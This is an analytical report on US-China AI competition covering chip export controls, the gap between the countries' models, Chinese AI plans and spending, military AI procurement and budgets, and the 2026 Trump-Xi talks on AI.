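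The law firm Mayer Brown found the legal basis novel. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights. The June letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, but BIS had published three opinions since 2009 saying that remote use of software was not an export. An American customer of Anthropic that has staff in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

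The letter was an odd way to hold back China, because it also applied to Britain and Canada and took the models away from Americans. Still, the government took Anthropic's most powerful models off the market over a security risk, which counts against the idea that Washington accepts no limits for fear of losing. But the limit lasted only two and a half weeks, and the government imposed it without any idea of how a licence system would work.

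By the end of July, after K3 came out, the administration was reportedly considering a ban on some Chinese models, including K3, and Bessent had raised the possibility of putting companies on the Entity List. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Anthropic didn't sign, but Dario Amodei wrote that it had never called for a ban on open-weight models. McGuire said that nobody in Washington was trying to ban open models in general, and that the concern was about Chinese ones.

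A ban could keep K3 out of American government offices and large companies, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. It would also affect American firms that use Chinese models in their own products, such as Cursor, which built a coding model on one. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using K3. BIS did not list Moonshot that summer or autumn.

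### What the gap means for chip controls

In January 2025 Amodei put DeepSeek's V3 seven to ten months behind American models, and in May 2026 CAISI put V4 about eight months behind. The lag hardly changed, although Washington banned the H20, allowed it again and licensed the H200 in the meantime. Critics of the controls can fairly say that they haven't widened the gap. Supporters can reply that Chinese companies kept up only by renting Blackwell chips and copying American models, and that the US government should now stop both.

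In the Institute for Progress's model, a 16-fold American advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, or 3.25 months per doubling. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of what China can use for frontier training. Losing all of them would raise the American advantage to about 24-fold and, at that rate, add only about two months to the lead. The model suggests that stopping distillation completely would add 6.5 months.

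Anthropic has argued that closing both loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The lower figure is close to the model's 13-month estimate without distillation. At the same rate, a 24-month lead would require an advantage of about 170-fold. The relationship between the advantage and the lead could change if AI takes over more of the research, because the country with more chips could then run many more automated researchers. Hawks expect this to happen, and it is a better argument for strict controls than the present gap.

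Nobody in Washington could tell Qian how large a lead would be enough, and she concluded that the implicit answer was always a larger one. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, Sacks has said that America is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". But if Chinese companies depend on learning from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. ChinaTalk's article argues that if American companies delayed each new model by an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the gap might barely change.

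A lag of eight months also doesn't measure how long China would need to reach today's American level. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls that time the forward-looking gap and says it depends on future computing power, among other things. If the chip controls start to limit Chinese training runs more severely, the forward-looking gap would grow before the usual measures showed it.

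Comparisons of the best models also leave out how many people each company can serve. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of K3's launch because it had run out of computing power. Moonshot published the model's weights, which let other companies run it on their own chips, and Together AI and Modal offered it to customers the same day.

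## China's AI plans and spending

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It set no date for AGI, though many American officials and executives assume Beijing is racing to build it. The founders of several Chinese AI companies do want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American rivals.

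### What the plans contain

American fears of an AI race with China date from July 2017, when the State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to have a first-mover advantage.

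The plan's measurable targets were for the core AI industry's annual revenue, which was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. The plan also has a long list of research topics. One of them, which has no deadline of its own, is human-machine systems whose learning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

The AI Plus initiative of August 2025 is more practical. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), a translation, lists six fields for AI: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Officials want to use AI in crop breeding, elder care, disaster warnings and public tenders. The 70% and 90% targets cover agents and "smart terminal devices", which the State Council says include AI phones, connected cars and wearables. It didn't define what the percentages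 are a share of. If phones count, China could move much closer to 70% just by replacing old phones with AI phones.

AI Plus has one short paragraph on research into the models themselves, mostly about new designs and cheaper training. Another paragraph calls for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters. Transformer points out that the document mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

In March 2026, China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities up to 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the previous plan. His contribution to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, also noted military metaphors such as storming "heavily fortified positions". But Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI in Its New Five-Year Plan* (2026) called the tone on AI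 "remarkably subdued".

Both descriptions are fair, because the planners used much stronger language for some technologies than for others. In the English translation hosted by WKO, the Austrian chamber of commerce, they promise "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in six fields, including integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software. They also intend to "fully implement" AI Plus. They promise only feasibility studies for the largest computing clusters. General AI appears in half a sentence about "exploring pathways" towards it, and again under brain science, as a "brain-inspired general intelligence system".

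### The Chinese term for AGI

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The last two words mean artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general in the sense of usable for many purposes. Translators at CSET note that the phrase can mean either AGI or "general purpose AI", and they chose the second in one document. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, explains in the DigiChina forum that the Chinese term describes what a tool can be used for, while American definitions usually compare the system with a human mind.

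The difference matters because a chatbot that can write letters, translate and debug software is already general-purpose AI. An official plan for manufacturing, also translated by CSET, promotes three to five "general purpose large models" for factories, which are clearly models of the kind that exists now. But exploring pathways to general-purpose AI implies that it doesn't exist yet, so the planners probably meant something more capable than today's models, without committing themselves to the American idea of AGI.

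Translation can also make the commitment sound firmer than it is. In the WKO translation, China is "actively exploring" these pathways, but the Chinese sentence quoted in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has no word for "actively".

### Has AGI become official policy?

The Jamestown Foundation's October 2025 article *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* traces the shift from the 2017 plan's interest in "generalizable" intelligence, through local AGI initiatives that began in 2020, to Shanghai's classification of AGI subfields in April 2025. It argues that by then AGI had moved "from implicit objective to explicit policy goal", alongside the goal of broad adoption.

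The national documents fit this account only partly.

| Date | Document | What it contains on general AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2017 | New Generation plan | Related research topics, with no deadline for general AI |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting summary | A call to give attention to its development |
| August 2025 | AI Plus initiative | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Government Work Report, the yearly programme | Nothing |
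| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | A promise to explore pathways towards it |

The 2023 entry was the first time the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, had promoted general AI in a meeting summary, according to GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* suggests it was also the first time the phrase had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi Jinping. But when the Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, its first since 2018, Xi told members to be "strongly oriented toward applications", according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Four months later, the State Council left general AI out of AI Plus.

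The Five-Year Plan then brought the term back five months after the Jamestown article, which supports the article. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. If so, AGI is very unlikely to have been an explicit national goal in 2025, though it has become a more respectable research subject.

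A commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argued that even a brief mention of AGI would commit state resources, because Beijing judges provincial leaders by how well they carry out the plan. Local officials do respond to such targets. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes how they raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often with little regard for demand or the local power grid. But the incentive probably mostly favours adoption, because officials can show progress on it by counting robots and agents, and it's hard to see how anyone would score a province on exploring pathways to AGI.

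### Who is spending what

Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House committee that April, compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the combined $650 billion that the four largest American cloud companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, planned to spend in 2026. The American figure is a February estimate by the investment firm Bridgewater.

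| Who is paying | For what | Amount | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Data centres and other investment | $650 billion | 2026 |
| Alibaba | AI and cloud computing | $53 billion | Three years |
| China's national venture capital guidance fund | Robotics and other advanced technology | $138 billion | Many years |
| Third round of China's Big Fund | Chip industry | $47.5 billion | Many years |
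| Microsoft | Its stake in OpenAI | $13 billion | Total as of spring 2026 |
| Investors in Zhipu | Funding rounds and stock market listing | About $2 billion | Total as of spring 2026 |

The first two rows compare one Chinese company with four American ones. Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year. The American total is roughly 37 times as large, but the average American company in the group planned to spend about nine times as much as Alibaba. Alibaba may also have spent more than it first planned, since Chan's written testimony (2026) cites a September 2025 Bloomberg report that the company would exceed its original figure.

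The American research firm Rhodium Group found a similar ratio in a broader comparison, for which it added up spending on data centres company by company. According to its August 2026 report, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, American AI companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025.

The two Chinese state funds shouldn't be added to Alibaba's figure. Neither is mainly for training large models. The Big Fund pays for chip factories and equipment, and the $138 billion guidance fund uses government money to attract other investors, so not all of that total is state spending.

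### What the comparison leaves out

Electricity is much easier to get in China. Chan told the committee that the country added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind, and that in four years it had built as much capacity as the entire American grid. Charles Sun of Yale wrote in the DigiChina forum that some local governments have reportedly cut power bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. This subsidy mainly compensates for the chips' lower energy efficiency. If a Chinese chip needs 2.5 times as much electricity as an Nvidia chip for the same work, its power still costs 25% more at half price.

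Some Chinese AI spending also appears in other organisations' accounts. When ByteDance rents chips in Malaysia, the data centre's owner records the investment. City governments have paid for their own data centres, and the Five-Year Plan encourages officials to buy computing services, which provides companies with income rather than investment. Bank loans to small and medium-sized technology companies of every kind had reached 3.63 trillion yuan (about $500 billion) by the end of 2025, according to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society in the same forum.

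The same amount of money also buys more construction and engineering work in China than in the United States. It doesn't buy more smuggled Nvidia chips, and chips are a large part of the cost of an AI data centre. Some local money is wasted. Schaefer describes small, scattered data centres competing for the same few AI chips and using them less efficiently than a large cloud company would.

The American total is also too large for this purpose, because it includes data centres that serve customers worldwide and run advertising, video and ordinary business software.

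Epoch AI estimates that the United States has ended up with about seven times as much of the computing power sold since 2022 as China has. That falls between Rhodium's ratios of US to Chinese spending, which are five to one for 2022 and 2023 and ten to one for 2025. China's hidden money and lower costs are real, but they don't seem to have given it much more computing power than the published spending figures would suggest.

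### Companies that do want AGI

In July 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told employees in a memo that the company was still committed to AGI, according to Rhodium Group. Liang Wenfeng has said AGI is DeepSeek's goal, and Alibaba's leaders have also talked about pursuing it. Some have also talked about going beyond AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite as evidence against their view an October 2025 NBC News report whose headline said China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

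Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, would discount some of this because, according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he thinks most people use the term AGI to raise money. American founders have the same motive. But fundraising is a weak explanation in Liang's case, since he said AGI was his aim when a hedge fund was paying for everything and he had no outside investors.

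The Chinese state supports these companies but, according to Sun, doesn't tell them which models to build. In AI Plus, the State Council promised more public funding and "patient capital", meaning money from investors who will wait years for a return. Sun reports that Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's and Cambricon's chips because public-sector customers had come to expect it, and that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. State support keeps laboratories with AGI ambitions in business, but it rewards them for using Chinese chips and serving Chinese customers.

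Chinese developers are short of computing power as well as money. In May 2026 Liang reportedly told investors that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese ones were stuck at tens of billions. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion. Training a model that used 800 billion on the same amount of text would take about 22 times as much computing power as V3 did. Liang said Chinese developers were "far from being able to train" a model of that size.

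### If Beijing wanted AGI, would it pool its chips?

Sceptics such as Matt Sheehan can point to Beijing's documents and also to the fact that it has made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power. Transformer considers that step necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI on the American model.

The Five-Year Plan calls for national "monitoring and scheduling" of computing power. Schaefer explains that the network is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity, so that China gets more out of the chips it has. This suits small jobs and running finished models, but chips scattered across provinces are poorly suited to training the largest models. Still, if officials knew where all the chips were, they would find it easier to requisition them later.

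One reply to Sheehan is that Beijing may prefer AI adoption only because it is short of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks that relying entirely on scale wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories with fewer chips and less capital, whereas adoption uses the country's factories and industrial data. If the chip shortage is the whole explanation, Beijing's priorities could change quickly once Huawei can make enough chips.

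But Beijing had already set targets for industry and told planners to "remain oriented toward application" in its 2017 plan, five years before the chip controls. It also has a lasting reason to want adoption. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* explains that the government expects to have fewer resources in the coming decades and needs the economy to become more efficient.

Scarcity would also be a reason to concentrate chips if AGI were Beijing's top priority. China was very poor when it built its atomic bomb, and it succeeded by putting scarce people and materials into one programme. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies have the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s, not counting rented chips. Matching the 1.2 million at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre would take a third of them. That would be painful, and many of the chips wouldn't work well together, but a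 government that expected AGI to decide which country leads this century would at least try. Beijing instead leaves the chips spread among competing companies and keeps most of Nvidia's H200s out of the country.

Beijing may also be hiding a programme. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they write that China isn't obviously racing "at any rate in public". A secret project the size of China's largest known sites might go unnoticed, since outsiders often can't tell who is using a data centre. One on the scale of Colossus 2 would be much harder to hide, because its buildings and cooling equipment would show up in satellite images, and Chinese companies would notice that a third of the country's AI chips were missing.

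A better objection is that Chinese officials might be pursuing AGI by a different route. Zhu doubts that larger language models will produce it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, believe that AGI must have a body and learn by acting in the physical world. A state that agreed with them would fund robots and brain research before giant computing clusters. China does fund both, and they are prominent in the Five-Year Plan. Chan reports that local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators generate training data for robots. Robots are also useful in factories and care homes, so this spending doesn't show that China has a plan for AGI. But the possibility of a different route makes the absence of a giant cluster better evidence against an American-style race than against any Chinese interest in AGI.

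### Pressure to change course in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model gave Beijing a more immediate reason to want a leading model. Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security company 360, called the result "one-way transparency", in which Americans can find flaws in Chinese software that China can't yet see. Rhodium Group argues that this left Beijing less satisfied with "good enough" open models, because Chinese companies can't repair flaws that only a better model can find. This is a strong argument about what Beijing has reason to do, but it doesn't establish that Chinese leaders have changed their plans.

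On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi repeated China's support for open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai. This suggests that Beijing does not expect a lasting advantage from having the best model, since American companies can download open Chinese models too. The evidence is limited, however, because China is behind and gives away less by publishing than the United States would. Rhodium expects Beijing may become less willing to support open releases as models grow more dangerous. New limits on publishing, or a decision to give one laboratory most of the country's best chips, would be better evidence of a change in policy than another mention of general AI in a plan.

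### Shared by companies more than by governments

DeepSeek and Zhipu have the same goal as OpenAI and Anthropic, and they measure themselves against American models. Competition between the companies therefore largely meets the test of a shared goal. The Chinese companies have less money and fewer chips, but they can be far behind and still be competitors.

The Chinese government has focused mostly on spreading AI through the economy and making its own chips. Chan describes a Chinese effort like the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to make China's chip industry self-sufficient. Such an industry would also make a later push for AGI possible, so hawks have reason to watch it. For now, the documents and spending don't support the claim that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI.

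The American government also only partly fits the description of an arms race. The $650 billion is private money, and Chorzempa found striking similarities between the Five-Year Plan and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Both governments want to speed up AI development and use, and both favour open models. China also offers its models and equipment to developing countries, which competes directly with David Sacks's aim of having the world run on American technology. Getting other countries to use their technology is more clearly a shared goal of the two governments than AGI is, but it is a contest for market share.

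Hacking is the most likely exception. A model that finds flaws in the other country's software is useful to any government, and if one side leads, the other is exposed. If Beijing tries to match Mythos for that reason, the two governments will be seeking the same capability, whether or not either believes in AGI.

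## Military AI in the United States and China

Both countries' armed forces want AI for many uses besides hacking. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes its navy and air force, has advertised for software that helps choose targets, steers groups of drones and finds objects under the sea. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $120 billion for drones, other autonomous systems and AI. BIS has justified its chip controls largely by what AI could do for the PLA, so the evidence on military use is also relevant to whether the controls serve their stated purpose.

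### What the Chinese military asks for

The PLA publishes many of its requests for bids, partly to attract companies that have never worked for it. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (*China's Military AI Wish List*, 2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They found that the PLA was strongly interested in decision support, meaning software that combines data from many sources and suggests what a commander should do. Many armies want this, but the PLA also hopes it will make up for weaknesses in its officers. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for software to recognise objects in sonar data, interfere with satellite signals or produce deepfakes.

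The figure of 9,000 probably overstates the size of the effort. The researchers counted anything that might support AI, including virtual-reality equipment and data collection, and checked only part of the collection by hand. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, so much of the work was probably experimental. The collection leaves out classified requests, and a request doesn't show that the PLA received a working system.

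Contract awards are better evidence of what China's military bought. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years to 1,560 organisations, only 338 of which won more than one. Of the 15 most frequent winners, 11 were state-owned companies or institutions with defence links. China's policy of military-civil fusion has therefore brought in many new suppliers without displacing the old ones.

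The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has more access to secret information, but also a reason to stress the threat from China. Even so, its annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), was fairly restrained about Chinese military AI. It described the AI features that Chinese arms makers advertised at a 2024 air show as either modest or aspirational. The unmanned systems on offer generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

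### Commercial models in the army

The PLA also wants to use widely used chatbots. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes requests from 2025 for DeepSeek models to translate documents, analyse flight paths and help command groups of unmanned vehicles. That March, a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, that could connect to DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

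In November 2026 two House committees published further examples. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the PLA has explored using Moonshot's Kimi and other Chinese models to write medical records and to develop software on isolated internal networks. The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees didn't know what was discussed.

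DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, so the PLA can download a model and run it on an isolated network without the company's help or knowledge. A PLA request for DeepSeek therefore doesn't show that the company works for the military. It does support BIS's 2022 argument that controls aimed only at known military users would lose their effect. BIS based that argument on military-civil fusion, but the PLA could get an open-weight model even if its developer didn't want to work with the military.

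American models also reach the PLA indirectly, in a way that chip controls do nothing to stop. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, found that military researchers had trained their own systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

The Pentagon also relies on commercial AI, and does so openly. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial models. Google's Gemini came first, and xAI's Grok was due in early 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025).

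### The Pentagon's strategy, budget and new command

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) that ordered seven "pace-setting projects". One is to develop AI agents that help manage battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. A second is to test new ways of fighting with and against AI, and a third is to improve combat simulations. GenAI.mil is to serve three million civilian and military staff.

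Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. New AI contracts must allow "any lawful use", which would stop a supplier from imposing its own limits on lawful military work. A board that meets monthly can waive internal rules that slow projects down. The strategy mentions an "AI arms race" once, in a paragraph about software parts that are easy to replace, and names no rival country.

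The budget request for fiscal year 2027 included large sums for these plans. The figures below come from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), except the second row, which comes from its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

| Purpose | Request |
| --- | --- |
| "Drone Dominance", including $14.4 billion for defences against drones | $53.6 billion |
| Other autonomous and remotely operated systems | $20.6 billion |
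| Government AI infrastructure, such as computing centres | $46.0 billion |
| "AI-enabled deterrence", with classified details | $2.4 billion |
| Extra money for the seven projects | $0.5 billion |

The last three rows total $48.9 billion, or 3.4% of the $1.45 trillion request. When Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race, he put AI's share of the fiscal 2020 budget at about 0.7%. If Congress approved the request, that part of his argument would be out of date.

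These are requests, however. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that everything in the table except the second row belongs to a $350 billion portion that the administration wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a special budget procedure. The growth in drone spending is also smaller than some headlines suggested. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that funding for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would grow 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought all unmanned efforts together for the first time.

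A fairer comparison is with the previous year's request, which included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The new total of $74.2 billion is about 4.5 times that combined $16.5 billion. The Pentagon describes the biggest part of the new total as a multi-year investment, so annual spending would grow more slowly.

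On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed services. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* reports that his memo set a target date of 1 October 2027 and that both chambers of Congress still have to approve the command. Senators had already proposed such a command while drafting the annual defence bill.

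### China, Ukraine or Silicon Valley?

The PLA's requests for equipment are good evidence that it is preparing to fight the United States in particular. Probasco and colleagues found a persistent interest in detecting American ships and submarines and in countering American satellites, two areas where the United States is strong. The Pentagon likewise reports that the PLA measures its concepts and capabilities against the United States, which the PLA calls the "strong enemy". The requests are more convincing than the label because the PLA wrote them to get equipment, not to impress anyone.

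But China has other reasons to buy military AI. It would be concerned about its own officers even without any American programme. The Pentagon also reports that the PLA has been trying to quickly apply its observations of autonomous systems in the war in Ukraine.

The United States has planned some of its drone purchases with China in mind. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's Replicator initiative aimed to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for use in the Pacific. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since absorbed the initiative, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

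More recently, officials have mostly pointed to Ukraine. The Pentagon's budget chapter on drones and AI cites "lessons learned from recent conflicts" and, like the AI strategy, names no rival. When Hegseth announced the new command, he described "Ukraine's lesson" as the need for a system built to adapt quickly, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that drones have caused an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Any army watching that war would probably want more drones, whatever its main rival was doing.

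Hegseth's strategy attributes the military race in AI to the speed of commercial innovation in the American private sector. This raises Ron Smith's identification problem again, because two armies that watch the same war and can buy from fast-moving AI companies at home would develop similar programmes even if they ignored each other.

The clearest American reaction to China in the Pentagon's 2027 budget request is the money for minerals. The Pentagon asked for $48.7 billion to secure critical minerals, including rare earths, slightly more than it requested for AI infrastructure. It cited reliance on foreign markets as a reason, and China had restricted exports of several of these minerals in the previous two years.

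### Would fewer chips weaken the Chinese military?

Export controls could weaken the PLA by keeping chips out of its own computers. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In 2024 a unit asked for 10 million core-hours, roughly what 1,140 processor cores provide in a year, on a supercomputer whose owner could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for 16 H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling using DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Two months later another request specified a server with H20s.

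Some PLA units have requested American chips, although Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them and doesn't need them. But McFaul and Bresnick can't tell how widely the PLA uses American chips, and many of the requests they read require Chinese technology. Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, also found PLA affiliates using Huawei's chips.

The numbers of chips requested are tiny compared with China's supply. If 500 requests had each asked for 16 H100s, the total would be 8,000, less than 0.2% of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress estimates Chinese companies can use. A shortage would hurt companies long before it hurt the army, because the government could give the army priority. Even if all new sales were banned, the army would still have older, smuggled and Chinese-made chips.

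The Pentagon's plans are the best reason to doubt this conclusion. If the Pentagon spent half of its $46 billion for AI infrastructure on Nvidia B300s at $40,000 each, it would get 575,000 chips, with the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s, or 30% of the Chinese total. If the PLA wanted AI on this scale, it would have to take chips from China's leading laboratories, and the export controls would then limit it severely. The public requests don't suggest that the PLA is attempting this, but a project that large might well be secret.

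Controls could also weaken the PLA by holding back the companies whose models it uses. This argument, made by McFaul and Bresnick, is more persuasive because DeepSeek and its competitors need far more chips than any known military project does. The effect would be a delay of about two months if Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, according to the Institute for Progress's model. That would hardly affect an army's use of AI to translate documents, but it might affect a hacking unit, since new models have brought sudden jumps in the ability to find software flaws.

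The US government has not been consistent about the military value of the H200. In 2023 BIS cited military uses when it tightened its chip rule, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that rule's main threshold. In December 2025, about two weeks after Trump announced the H200 sales, the Pentagon told Congress that limited access to high-performance AI chips had constrained China's AI sector in 2024. It added that language models could help the PLA with cyber operations, military decisions and propaganda.

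In its January 2026 rule, BIS kept the ban on military users and did not claim that the H200 had no military use. If the ban works, the PLA won't get H200s, but it could still download models that Chinese companies train on them and publish. Officials who take the Pentagon's warning seriously therefore have a better reason to limit the number of H200s than to screen the buyers.

### Closer to an arms race than the commercial contest

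Michael Wallace's test for an arms race, which Scharre used, requires abnormal growth in both countries' military spending. China's announced defence budget grew by 5.2% after inflation in 2024, just above the 4 to 5% that Wallace considered normal. The Pentagon estimates that China really spent 32 to 63% more than it announced, but that doesn't show how fast its spending grew. The American request for 2027 is about 42% above the 2026 budget, far beyond the 10% that Wallace associated with arms races. If Congress approved it, American spending growth would meet his threshold, but China's, on its published figures, would not.

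Those figures may miss part of China's buildup. In December 2026, a Washington defence consultancy estimated that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*).

Huntington's and Gray's definitions fit better, since neither sets a growth rate. The two countries have conflicting purposes over Taiwan, where the Pentagon believes China expects to be able to win a war by the end of 2027. Both are adding weapons, and each plans with the other in mind. They also want many of the same things from AI, and one side's success would directly threaten the other. Chinese software that finds submarines makes American submarines less safe, whereas a Chinese factory that runs on AI harms an American one only by competing with it.

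There is also little restraint. Hegseth told his department to weigh risks "as if we were at war". However, both governments accept that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

The military rivalry as a whole therefore comes much closer to an arms race than the competition between AI companies does, but AI is still a small part of it. AI accounts for 3.4% of a US budget request, and most of the Chinese projects that outsiders can see are small and short-term. Given the war in Ukraine, both countries would probably be buying more drones even if they were on good terms.

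## The 2026 talks between Trump and Xi on AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They agreed that their governments would hold talks about AI and warn each other of serious accidents. American officials also reported a spoken understanding that people should stay involved in military decisions. Neither government has announced a limit on the models, chips or weapons it may build.

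### The precedents of 2024

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The United States refused to offer chips in exchange for safety promises, and there was no second round of talks while Joe Biden was president.

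That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The agreement probably required little change from either country, since neither was known to be planning to give that decision to a machine.

### What each government reported in 2026

| Meeting | Both governments reported | Only Washington reported | Only Beijing reported |
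| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | A dialogue on AI | A "protocol" to keep advanced models from non-state actors | Nothing more |
| Washington, September | A dialogue, with another exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents | An agreement to say "super intelligence" | Trump's support for closer cooperation on AI |
| Shenzhen, November | A wish to make AI safer | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in major military operations | Xi's call to keep AI under human control |

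AI was not among the main results announced in May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and poultry but not AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) doesn't mention it either. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed the AI protocol to CNBC during the visit. A few days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, but he did not mention a protocol.

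The September meeting produced more. Teams led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI and trade in New York on 20 September. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned session as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. After the leaders met, both governments put the dialogue and the incident channel in writing. China's foreign ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

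Each government also credited the other's leader with more agreement than he showed in public. The White House wrote that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Beijing replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept calling the forum an AI dialogue. In the official Chinese account carried by the business news site Yicai, Trump told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more closely on it. Outside the White House, however, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because China wanted to stop American progress and "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

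Trump put the American lead at a year or more, but CAISI, his government's testing body, had estimated eight months that spring. Some people in China were just as suspicious of American motives. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

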